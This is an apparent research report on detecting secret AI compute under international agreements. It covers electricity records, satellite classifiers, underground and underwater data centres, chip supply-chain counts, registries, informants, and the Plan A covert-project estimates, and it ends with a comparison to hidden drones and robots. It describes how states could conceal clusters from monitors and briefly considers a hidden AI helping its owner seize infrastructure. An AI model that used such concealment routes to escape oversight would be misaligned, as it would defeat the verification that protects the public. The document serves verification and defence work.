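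Utilities already find hidden loads as small as an indoor cannabis farm. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kW, in a search for such farms. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as 16 H100s. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and compared the electricity entering each local line with the total its customers paid for. Thefts fell by more than 80%, probably mostly because of the smart meters, since the line comparisons started late. These comparisons only reveal unmetered electricity, so they would miss a covert data centre that pays its bills, and the utility would have little reason of its own to investigate a paying customer.

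Parshall also tried to detect small sites from the grid, without reading customers' meters. When 16 H100s start work, demand on the local line jumps by 26 kW. In tests on a line carrying about 1 MW, this was seven to eight times the usual fluctuation at night, but during the day ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kW. The main difficulty is false alarms. If each of the country's 200,000 local lines produced one a day, investigators would face about 6 million a month, and a workable national system would need a rate at least ten million times lower. Those figures should be treated with caution because they come from the paper's appendices, which Parshall says were mass-produced with AI.

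Neither method directly detects a small cluster that gets its power through a larger customer's meter. Parshall assumes the larger customer must use at least five times as much electricity as the cluster, which leaves about 235,000 places in the United States that could hide 16 chips. But a developer would need about 131 such sites to complete 10^26 FLOP within two years, and an authority only has to find one of them. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give the authority a 95% chance of finding at least one. It would need about twice as many if each visit to a site with hidden chips had only a 50% chance of finding them.

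Many large facilities draw power steadily, so steady demand is limited evidence of a secret AI project. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. Most of these have nothing to do with secret AI projects. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, as well as smelters and chip factories that run continuously. Investigators can use power records to list candidate sites, but they need other evidence to show which ones contain AI chips.

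### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes of facility, using their rule of thumb that 10,000 H100e need 10 MW. The last column gives their ratings for sites that nobody has tried to conceal.

| Size | Power | Visible cooling | How well physical detection works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Very large plant | Satellites, aircraft and power records all work |
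| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Satellites and aircraft work; power records help |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Satellites fail; aircraft and power records help |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | All three fail |

The biggest drop in how easily a facility can be identified from outside comes between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e. A facility for 10,000 fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs the kind of cooling usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100e the cooling no longer stands out, because air-cooled chillers are common on medium-sized buildings. A hundred H100e fit inside a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside. Aircraft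 can take sharper pictures than satellites, including from the side, but these pictures also show only the exterior, and a state can refuse to let aircraft fly over.

The only direct evidence for the 10 MW mark comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

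Four misses are too few to establish the size below which detection fails. A classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

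The result could also be too optimistic. Nobody had deliberately hidden the sites in the sample, so finding all the large ones is weak evidence that the method would find one whose builder expected satellite surveillance. False alarms would be a problem here too, since an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 5,900 of them among the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States.

As chips become more efficient, a data centre at the 10 MW mark can also provide more computing power. Under Parshall's assumptions about servers and cooling, 10 MW can run about 6,000 H100s, or enough B200s to match nearly 10,000 H100s.

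### Disguised and underground sites

Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings fall sharply when they assume that the owner is actively hiding the facility. They then rate satellites, aircraft and power records as only somewhat helpful at 100,000 H100e and ineffective at 10,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also predicts that inspectors will struggle with well-hidden sites with good security, and argues that satellite and infrared images are most useful for deciding where to inspect.

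Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider an ordinary-looking industrial building the easiest kind of hidden site to build. Its construction would not look unusual, and deliveries and staff would attract little attention. But the building would have to get rid of as much heat as any other data centre with the same chips, so it might be easier to detect once it was running.

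There are few places to hide a larger cluster. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete 10^27 FLOP in two years. They would draw 32 MW and need more than 5,000 square metres for the chips and their cooling. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use so much electricity that an extra 32 MW might go unnoticed, and all are in heavily documented industries. About half generate much of their own power. A cluster using that power would not show up on the utility's meter, but it would leave a discrepancy in other records, because such plants report their generation every month and sell any surplus through a metered connection. A country with more heavy industry and fewer public records would be harder to search.

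Underground sites have the advantage that engineers can walk in and repair the machines. Teague and colleagues mention mines and excavated cavities with their own power supply, where the building work might pass for mining or civil engineering. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. Once a site is running, seismic sensors might also pick up vibrations from fans and compressors. The sensors have to be close by, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Rock can't absorb 100 MW of heat indefinitely, so the heat has to come out through air or water, where a thermal camera might find it.

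There is no public count of how many hidden data centres investigators have found or missed, so the detection rate is unknown. Optimistic and pessimistic views about detection both rely on engineering arguments about what a hidden site would need.

### Underwater sites

A few companies have put data centres on the seabed, where cold water cools them. The best-documented example is Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kW and contained no GPUs. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan, each with about 400 servers.

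Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could secretly train a frontier model using 100,000 H100e in underwater capsules. They estimate that the cluster would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No independently verified underwater capsule has reached 2 MW, and Natick's drew about an eighth as much.

Powering and cooling an underwater cluster looks feasible. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and in an early Natick test cooling took only 3% of the power. Networking is harder, because a cluster this size needs hundreds of switches with dense, precise cabling between them, and some of the usual optical links reach only about 50 metres. Teague and colleagues think a determined state could solve this at a high cost.

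Maintenance is the main obstacle to training AI in sealed underwater capsules. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Some of the most common repairs are simple, such as reseating an optical connector or cleaning dust off a fibre, but they need a person on site. Broken equipment in a sealed capsule can't be repaired until a ship lifts the capsule out of the water. A state could install a great deal of spare equipment, but the training run would still cost more and take longer. Distributed training would reduce the need for fast links between capsules, but it would not make the equipment inside them easier to repair.

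A working underwater data centre would be hard to detect. At the depth of existing capsules, about 35 metres, the heat would mostly disperse before it reached the surface. Teague and colleagues expect surface warming to be smaller than natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5 °C, except in shallow, calm water. Satellites have followed warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but the plant released far more heat, and released it at the surface. HotSat-2's sharper images would not help much, because its camera lacks the infrared channels that scientists use to measure sea temperature accurately.

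Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply (100 or 120 cycles per second). By a rough estimate, an underwater microphone might pick up the hum from 5 to 20 km away. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 km from its coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside it. It would also pick up ships, wind farms and pumping stations, which hum at similar frequencies. To confirm that the source was a data centre, investigators would probably need an underwater drone with sonar, which the host country could easily notice. An agreement could solve this by allowing microphones and sonar surveys in places where such sites might be.

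An underwater cluster would be much easier to detect during construction. Only the 14 to 17 countries that can design and build full-sized submarines have shipyards suited to making large pressure-resistant hulls. Of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that the cluster would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot those that stop broadcasting. Ships would also have to return for repairs, which would be the only activity left to detect if a state finished building before monitoring began. Even so, Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites much less likely than underground or disguised ones.

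### Could a frontier-scale site stay hidden?

Parshall says satellites can easily identify a single large data centre, which would mean a developer could not hide a frontier-scale site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Part of the disagreement is about size, since Colossus 2 is now about eleven times as large as the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range. The underwater cluster that Teague and colleagues found barely practical was less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2. A secret site as large as today's largest is therefore very unlikely, but a smaller hidden cluster could still do a lot of training.

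There is little evidence either way on whether monitors can detect data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Clymer's classifier supports the view that they can, but only for sites built in the open. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors can't rule out concealed facilities of this size, but they don't identify any, and they say that active concealment needs more study.

Investigators could find a site with 100,000 H100e through its construction, cooling or power supply, and it would probably not stay secret for long in a country that shares its electricity records. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would still be enough to train a model on GPT-4's scale, but it might well escape every method described here if it were in an existing building in a country that shares no information.

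Analysts who miss a site at first can still look for evidence of it in old satellite images, which satellite companies keep and which are usually easier to obtain than new ones. If a shipping record or an informant points to an address, analysts can check these images to see when builders cleared the land, when the cooling equipment arrived and how much of it there was.

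## Tracing chips, money and people

Investigators may be able to find a data centre that looks like an ordinary warehouse by tracing the chips inside it. Every AI chip comes from one of a handful of factories, somebody pays for it, and people have to install and maintain it. Records and witnesses from these stages can lead investigators to the site. Investigators can also use production records to estimate the maximum amount of hidden compute, even when they don't know where it is.

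### Counting chips at the source

An advanced AI chip combines logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data. Factories print the finest logic circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A later step, advanced packaging, joins the logic and memory into one component. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that few companies can do any of these steps.

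| Stage | Suppliers | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML only | Machines delivered to each factory |
| Advanced logic | TSMC, for almost all of it | Silicon wafers processed |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory units sold to each chip maker |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale | Finished chips |

Inspectors could monitor nearly all production by visiting a small number of sites, and could compare one stage with another. If TSMC packaged a million chips but reported 900,000, the memory makers' deliveries would be too high for the reported output.

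Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, because the factories that make them are too large and complex. If an agreement tracked every new chip into a monitored data centre, investigators would only have to search for chips made before tracking began. In the worst case, governments could halt chip production.

China's own production is harder for outsiders to count. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip production range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), though the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. The gap of about 600,000 chips equals about 400,000 H100e at the average performance Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's chips. An agreement would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as in Taiwan.

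Chip companies rarely publish exact unit sales, so outsiders estimate them from revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) does this for Nvidia and AMD by dividing revenue from AI chips by an estimated average price. AMD's AI chips brought in about $5 billion in 2024. If all of that had come from its MI300X chip, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, AMD would have sold between 330,000 and 500,000. The high estimate is about 50% above the low one because of uncertainty about the price alone.

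Estimates based on the supply chain can be more accurate. In early 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. thought this was too low and put the total stock at about 2.5 million, mainly because two of Amazon's sites already seemed to hold 1.3 million. After Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI (2026) cut the estimate to about 1.4 million. The bank's prediction was much closer to this revised figure, although it covered a slightly different period.

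That correction removed about 730,000 H100e from the world total. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, or roughly a million H100e. Errors of this size could conceal a very large secret project. Governments with access to the manufacturers' production records would avoid most of these errors.

### Subtracting the known owners

Once investigators know how many chips exist, they can subtract the ones they have accounted for:

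largest possible hidden stock = total production − verified holdings.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this to Epoch AI's ownership data for the end of 2025.

| Owner | Computing capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million H100e | 78% |
| Chinese customers, not named individually | 1.12 million H100e | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million H100e | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million H100e | 100% |

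Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but Epoch AI's ownership estimates are in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. The unit matters because a million missing H100e could be only 400,000 B200s.

According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the five biggest American owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An authority that audited those five would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute.

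The remainder of 3.36 million is probably too high. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated that category and the total by about a million H100e. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, the remainder should be about 2.4 million.

The Chinese figure is probably too low because it excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives China just over 5% of the world's compute without them. Adding Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e would bring China's total to about 1.8 million H100e. Those chips would have to be subtracted from another category, most likely "everyone else", which would then have about 1.7 million H100e.

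Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size would be nearly as large as Colossus 2, so the limit rules out little except a secret site bigger than any known one.

The latest public breakdown of owners covers only 2025, and the world's stock has grown since. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, a stock of 20 million H100e would have grown to about 60 million today. Extrapolating an older, lower total at a slower rate gives 40 million. If investigators still couldn't account for 5% of the 60 million, that would be about 3 million H100e.

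Subtracting known holdings from total production also magnifies errors. If production was 10% higher than Epoch AI estimates, but its figures for known owners are right, the untraced remainder would grow by 2 million H100e, or 60%. The error is likely to be smaller in practice, because Epoch AI estimates many owners' holdings as shares of total sales. If its estimates for every category were 10% too low, the remainder would rise only from 3.36 million to 3.7 million.

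### Why an untraced chip need not be hidden

Most untraced chips probably belong to businesses that Epoch AI doesn't track individually, such as smaller cloud companies. Nobody has asked these owners to declare their chips, and analysts have concentrated on the biggest buyers.

Other chips have been sold but are not yet running. Nvidia and similar companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a server manufacturer. The chips then have to go into servers, travel to a data centre and wait for installation. Assuming that this takes three months, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. Most of the other 4 million, which is more than the whole "everyone else" category, were still being delivered or installed rather than hidden.

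A chip with a known owner can also be hidden. The Southeast Asian firm in the Super Micro case was a named customer, and its purchases looked normal in the sales data until investigators asked where the servers were. A government could order a well-known company to set some of its chips aside. The subtraction therefore gives an upper limit on hidden chips only if inspectors have verified what the known owners hold, which Epoch AI cannot do from public information.

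### Registries and payments

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Most rely on records of the chips, and fewer use financial records or information from people.

| Method | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 of 8 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 of 8 |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 of 8 |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 of 8 |
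| Financial intelligence | 2 of 8 |
| Monitoring of researchers' employment | 2 of 8 |

A registry would list every chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards, and owners would report each sale or move. The United States could begin without a treaty. CNAS (2025) argues that BIS already has the authority to require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip. IFP, another Washington think tank, also wants BIS to keep track of sales of American chips. A smuggler could lie in the notice, but investigators would then have a specific statement to check.

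They would not need to check every chip. If a fraction f of an owner's registered chips is missing and an inspector picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips, about 50,000 of which Nvidia did not count at Megaspeed's sites. If those 50,000 were all missing from a registry, f would be 37%, and ten random checks would have a 99% chance of revealing a problem. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance. The formula assumes that the inspector can recognise a fake. An inspector who only read labels could check every "dummy" server that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case and find nothing wrong.

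Payments can connect companies that look unrelated in the chip records. A purchase of 10,000 H100s usually involves banks, lenders and auditors. Financial investigators can check whether a new cloud company has enough customers or capital to justify its purchases, and whether two buyers get their money from the same source. These checks could help when a compliance hold on one company leads the real buyer to order through another.

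C4ADS has used trade and ownership records to trace diverted shipments, and Bloomberg has used them to trace Megaspeed's imports, but neither established where all the chips went. Public records seem to be a good source of leads, but someone with legal powers has to follow them up.

Financial tracing works less well against a state, which can pay from a secret budget through banks it controls. Payments to foreign suppliers still pass through the suppliers' own accounts, but a government that buys from its domestic chip industry may leave no financial record that outsiders can reach.

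### Informants, whistleblowers and specialist staff

The United Nations includes whistleblower protections among the tools for verifying AI agreements. Someone who works at a hidden site can report things that satellite images don't show, such as who owns the chips and what they are running. In 1986, for example, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs taken inside it, which suggested that Israel had far more nuclear weapons than outsiders had thought. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

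As Vanunu's case suggests, domestic whistleblower laws are unlikely to help when the government itself is hiding the project. An international agreement would need to offer informants something outside the country, such as asylum or a reward.

Human sources can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological-weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used his story to argue for war. An authority that received a tip about a hidden data centre would want to check it against electricity records or satellite images before accusing anyone.

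How likely a leak is depends on the number of people who know. If 110 people work on a secret project and each has an independent 0.2% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.998^110 ≈ 20%.

With 20 people it would be only 4%. The 0.2% is an assumption, since nobody has good data on how often such people talk. Koopmanschap and Barten give no numbers, but they also observe that smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less attention.

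An authority could also watch for specialists who disappear from public life. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The equivalent today would be a group of chip engineers or AI researchers who stopped publishing or left their jobs at about the same time.

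That signal is weaker in AI because many companies already keep their research private for commercial reasons. A project might also need fewer specialists as AI systems take over more of the research. Monitoring researchers' jobs would intrude on thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, which may be one reason only two of the eight proposals include it.

### The Plan A estimates

The most detailed public attempt to estimate how much compute a state could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the group thinks governments should do rather than what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.

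One of the scenario's supplements, on covert projects, assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement begins, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently too. It counts chips as successfully diverted if the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence of violation". On these assumptions, China could keep 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval), with a median of about 1.5 million H100e.

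According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by someone who wrote parts of the scenario, most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The post says this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare.

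In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power at the start of 2029. The secret project has about 500,000, or about 0.25% of the total.

| Figure | Computing capacity | Share of 200 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% interval | 200,000 H100e | 0.1% |
| Secret project in the scenario | 500,000 H100e | 0.25% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% |
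| Top of the 80% interval | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4% |
| Everything outside the 98.5% | 3 million H100e | 1.5% |

The 98.5% figure is therefore cautious, close to the top of the interval. At the median, investigators would have located more than 99%.

The AI Futures Project team wrote that the median of 1.5 million "is before accounting for detection", in reply to a reader of *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research. This figure estimates how much China could divert, without considering whether anyone would later find the project. In the post, the team also writes that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

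The smuggling record gives some reason to think Plan A's interval is too low. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e was about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the interval. But smugglers moved those chips over several years, when enforcement was weak and no inspectors were counting. The same chips would be 0.3% of a world total of 200 million H100e. Plan A's interval looks reasonable if governments start tracking chips well before an agreement, but optimistic if they wait until they sign one.

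The plan also depends heavily on customer records. These may be good enough for most chips, since a few large companies own most of them. They are least reliable for chips that someone wants to hide, because the buyer has a strong reason to give the seller a false name or destination.

### Whether a small hidden project would matter

The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to fall far behind because it has so little compute. It estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e goes to AI research. A secret project with 1.5 million has about one sixty-seventh as much, which is a little under two tenfold cuts. If the rule still holds over that range, the project would be slower by a factor of

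6^1.82 ≈ 26,

or between 10 and 44 using the ends of the interval. Progress that took everyone else a year would take the secret project one to four decades. With 500,000 H100e, the factor would be about 60. This is broadly consistent with the statement in Astral Codex Ten that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, but it stretches an uncertain rule well beyond the tenfold cut it was meant for.

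A secret project that is tiny by 2029 standards would still be large by 2025 standards. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 and SpaceXAI 615,000, and that one million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The hidden project could therefore develop capable AI, but its importance would depend on whether better algorithms could make up for having less hardware than everyone else.

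One critic of the plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues in the online discussion that researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controls on large clusters would not prevent this. Another, commenting on the follow-up post, calculates that the 1.5 million H100e of hidden chips can perform at least 1.5 million petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second), and assumes that a human brain needs only one. If that highly uncertain assumption holds, the right algorithm could run more than a million human-level minds on those chips.

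The AI Futures Project replies that this is why Plan A restricts algorithmic research and lets legal projects advance mainly by adding chips. A secret project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. Another participant in the discussion supports the plan, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. If that is right, a small project would struggle to discover much on its own or to benefit from methods that only work at scale. The critics' objection is strongest if the remaining 10% includes a breakthrough, which nobody can rule out.

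How much a hidden project matters also depends on what everyone else is allowed to build. Some critics would rather destroy most chips and the factories that make them. A member of the AI Futures Project answers that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage under Plan A, because legal projects would be so far ahead, but that if most chips had been destroyed, the same project could take the lead after years of improving its algorithms.

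A critic who favours destroying the factories is less worried, arguing that most AI chips probably fail after about five years and that a secret project could not replace them. To turn a smarter AI into military power, its owner would also have to build robots, drones and more computers, which would stand out in a world with little advanced industry. Under Plan A, by contrast, a hidden AI might help its owner seize some of the huge legal data centres and robot factories that already exist. The AI Futures Project finds these arguments about evenly balanced, and one of its members says it is not "obvious either way how it would go".

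### How the chance of discovery adds up

Time is on the investigators' side if a secret project needs a decade. Suppose that they have a 20% chance of discovering it in any year. The chance that it survives one year is 80%, so the chance of discovery within five years is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%,

and within ten years it is 89%. The critic who wants to dismantle the chip industry puts the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70%, which is about what five or six such years would give.

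Each year has to be a fresh chance for this to work. Suppose instead that half of all secret projects are careless, with a 40% yearly chance of discovery, and the other half are so well hidden that the available methods never find them. The average in the first year is still 20%. Over five years, though, the chance of discovery is

0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5) ≈ 46%,

and after ten years it is only 50%. Waiting longer barely helps, because by then the careless projects have nearly all come to light and only the well-hidden ones remain.

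A failed search is also evidence. Suppose that an authority thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden project, and then carries out a search that would find one 80% of the time. Out of 100 such situations, 20 would involve a real project, and the search would miss 4 of them. In the other 80, there is nothing to find. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden project is therefore

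4 ÷ (4 + 80) ≈ 5%.

A second failed search would reduce the probability to about 1% if it were as good as the first and independent of it. If it would miss the same four projects for the same reasons, the probability would stay at 5% however many times the authority repeated the search. These results also assume that a search finds 80% of hidden projects. If it found only 40%, one failed search would leave a probability of 13%, and no public data show which detection rate is closer to the truth.

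Using several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each found half of all hidden projects, together they would find 87.5%, and if all three found nothing, the initial 20% probability that a hidden project exists would fall to 3%. If the three methods always succeeded or failed together, they would find only 50%, and the probability would fall only to 11%.

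Sales records, a chip registry and know-your-customer checks can all depend on the same buyer's statement about who will use the chips, so they are not necessarily independent. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the same insiders arranged the orders, the false leases and the friendly auditor. Electricity meter readings or a disaffected technician's account would add more to those records than another form completed by the buyer, because neither relies on the buyer's word.

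## How hidden compute compares with hidden drones and robots

A government that worries about a rival's hidden computing power may also worry about hidden drones and robots, since either could change the balance of power before anyone noticed. Nobody seems to have published a study that compares the two. Most recent figures on drones come from the war in Ukraine, and most figures on humanoid robots come from market researchers, so the comparison has to combine numbers collected for other purposes.

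Physical autonomous systems are machines that act in the physical world with little human control. Few of today's drones and robots fully fit that description. Small attack drones usually have a human pilot, larger ones mostly fly a programmed route, and most humanoid robots entertain people or collect training data.

### Prices and production

The most common small attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which sends video to a pilot who steers it into a target. Just Security puts the price in Ukraine at $300 to $400 and reports that production rose from a few thousand in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025. Larger models can cost more. Vector's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias (roughly $240 to $840) for a 10-inch drone. More than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPV drones, with a combined capacity of over 8 million a year, according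 to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026).

American small drones cost more than ten times as much. The US War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* gives a price of $5,000 in June 2026 and a target of about $3,000. The target in an earlier plan was $2,300, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The Pentagon ordered 30,000 drones in the first round and planned in September to buy about 60,000 more, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The price is probably high partly because the programme is trying to move its supply chain to the United States.

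Among larger military drones, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136 is the most useful comparison, because Russia builds it in large numbers. It is a single-use drone that reportedly flies more than 2,000 km with a warhead of up to 90 kg. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, cites estimates of $20,000 to $50,000 each, but adds that Ukrainian analysts consider $50,000 to $70,000 more realistic. Ukraine's comparable FP-1 costs about $55,000, and its maker builds around 100 a day. The reusable American MQ-9 Reaper, by contrast, costs roughly $30 million, so even a rich state owns only a few hundred.

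Russia's main factory for these drones is at Yelabuga, in Tatarstan. It reportedly makes more than 5,500 a month, according to *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, a study of satellite images by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

Humanoid robots are the newest of these industries. Fortune (2026) reports that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) cites a December count by Counterpoint Research of more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. The largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai, had revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of the year and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 per robot, though the average price may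 be lower because some of the revenue may come from other products and services.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain even though the makers advertise their sales. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 humanoids worldwide, while TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100. A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). These totals differ by thousands, so they would not reveal a hidden fleet of a few thousand robots.

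Robots that a company builds for itself may not appear in shipment figures. Tesla was making several hundred Optimus robots a week by August 2026 and kept most of them for testing, training and data collection, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).

### What $5 billion buys

Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* estimates that Meta's data centre in Eagle Mountain, Utah, cost $5.0 billion and has 151,000 H100e, and that its computing equipment draws 133 MW. The cost, including the building, is about $33,000 per H100e, about the same as AgiBot's revenue per humanoid. At 40% utilisation, the site could perform 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as xAI used to train Grok 4.

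The last column of the table uses the same $5 billion to cover both purchase and running costs. Comparing purchase prices alone would be unfair, because a drone is no use without someone to launch it.

| What the money buys | Price each | Number, purchase only | Number, with running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $33,000 per H100e | 151,000 H100e | 140,000 H100e |
| Small drones | $350 | 14 million | 7 million |
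| Larger one-way drones | $50,000 | 100,000 | 67,000 |
| Humanoid robots | $31,000 | 161,000 | 83,000 |

The running costs are rough assumptions. For compute, they cover three years of electricity at $70 per MWh (about $100 million a year) and 300 staff at $100,000 each. For small drones, they double the price to cover munitions, batteries, control equipment, transport and pilots. For larger drones, they add half the price for launchers, storage, transport and crews. For humanoids, they cover three years of maintenance at 20% of the price per year, 10% of the price for transport and charging equipment, and one technician at $50,000 a year for every 20 robots. Doubling any of these allowances would not bring the numbers in the four rows much closer together.

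Compute is the cheapest to run relative to its price, because three years of electricity and staff add less than 8% to that price. The humanoids would need about 4,200 technicians. The number of drone pilots depends on how quickly the owner wants to use the drones. If each pilot flew 2,000 a year, or five to six a day, 7 million drones would keep about 3,600 pilots busy for a year. Launching even 100,000 at once would take 100,000 pilots, unless software flew them. Hidden AI could add most to a stock of ordinary drones by replacing these pilots.

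The purchases also differ greatly as a share of world supply. The 151,000 H100e are less than half a per cent of the world's stock of 40 to 60 million. The 83,000 humanoids would take more than a year of world production at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. A state could not hide an order that size from the industry and would need to build its own factories instead. Yelabuga would need about a year to make the larger drones. The seven million small drones equal Ukraine's planned production of all types of military drone in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

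### The comparison on other measures

| Measure | Compute | Small drones | Larger one-way drones | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
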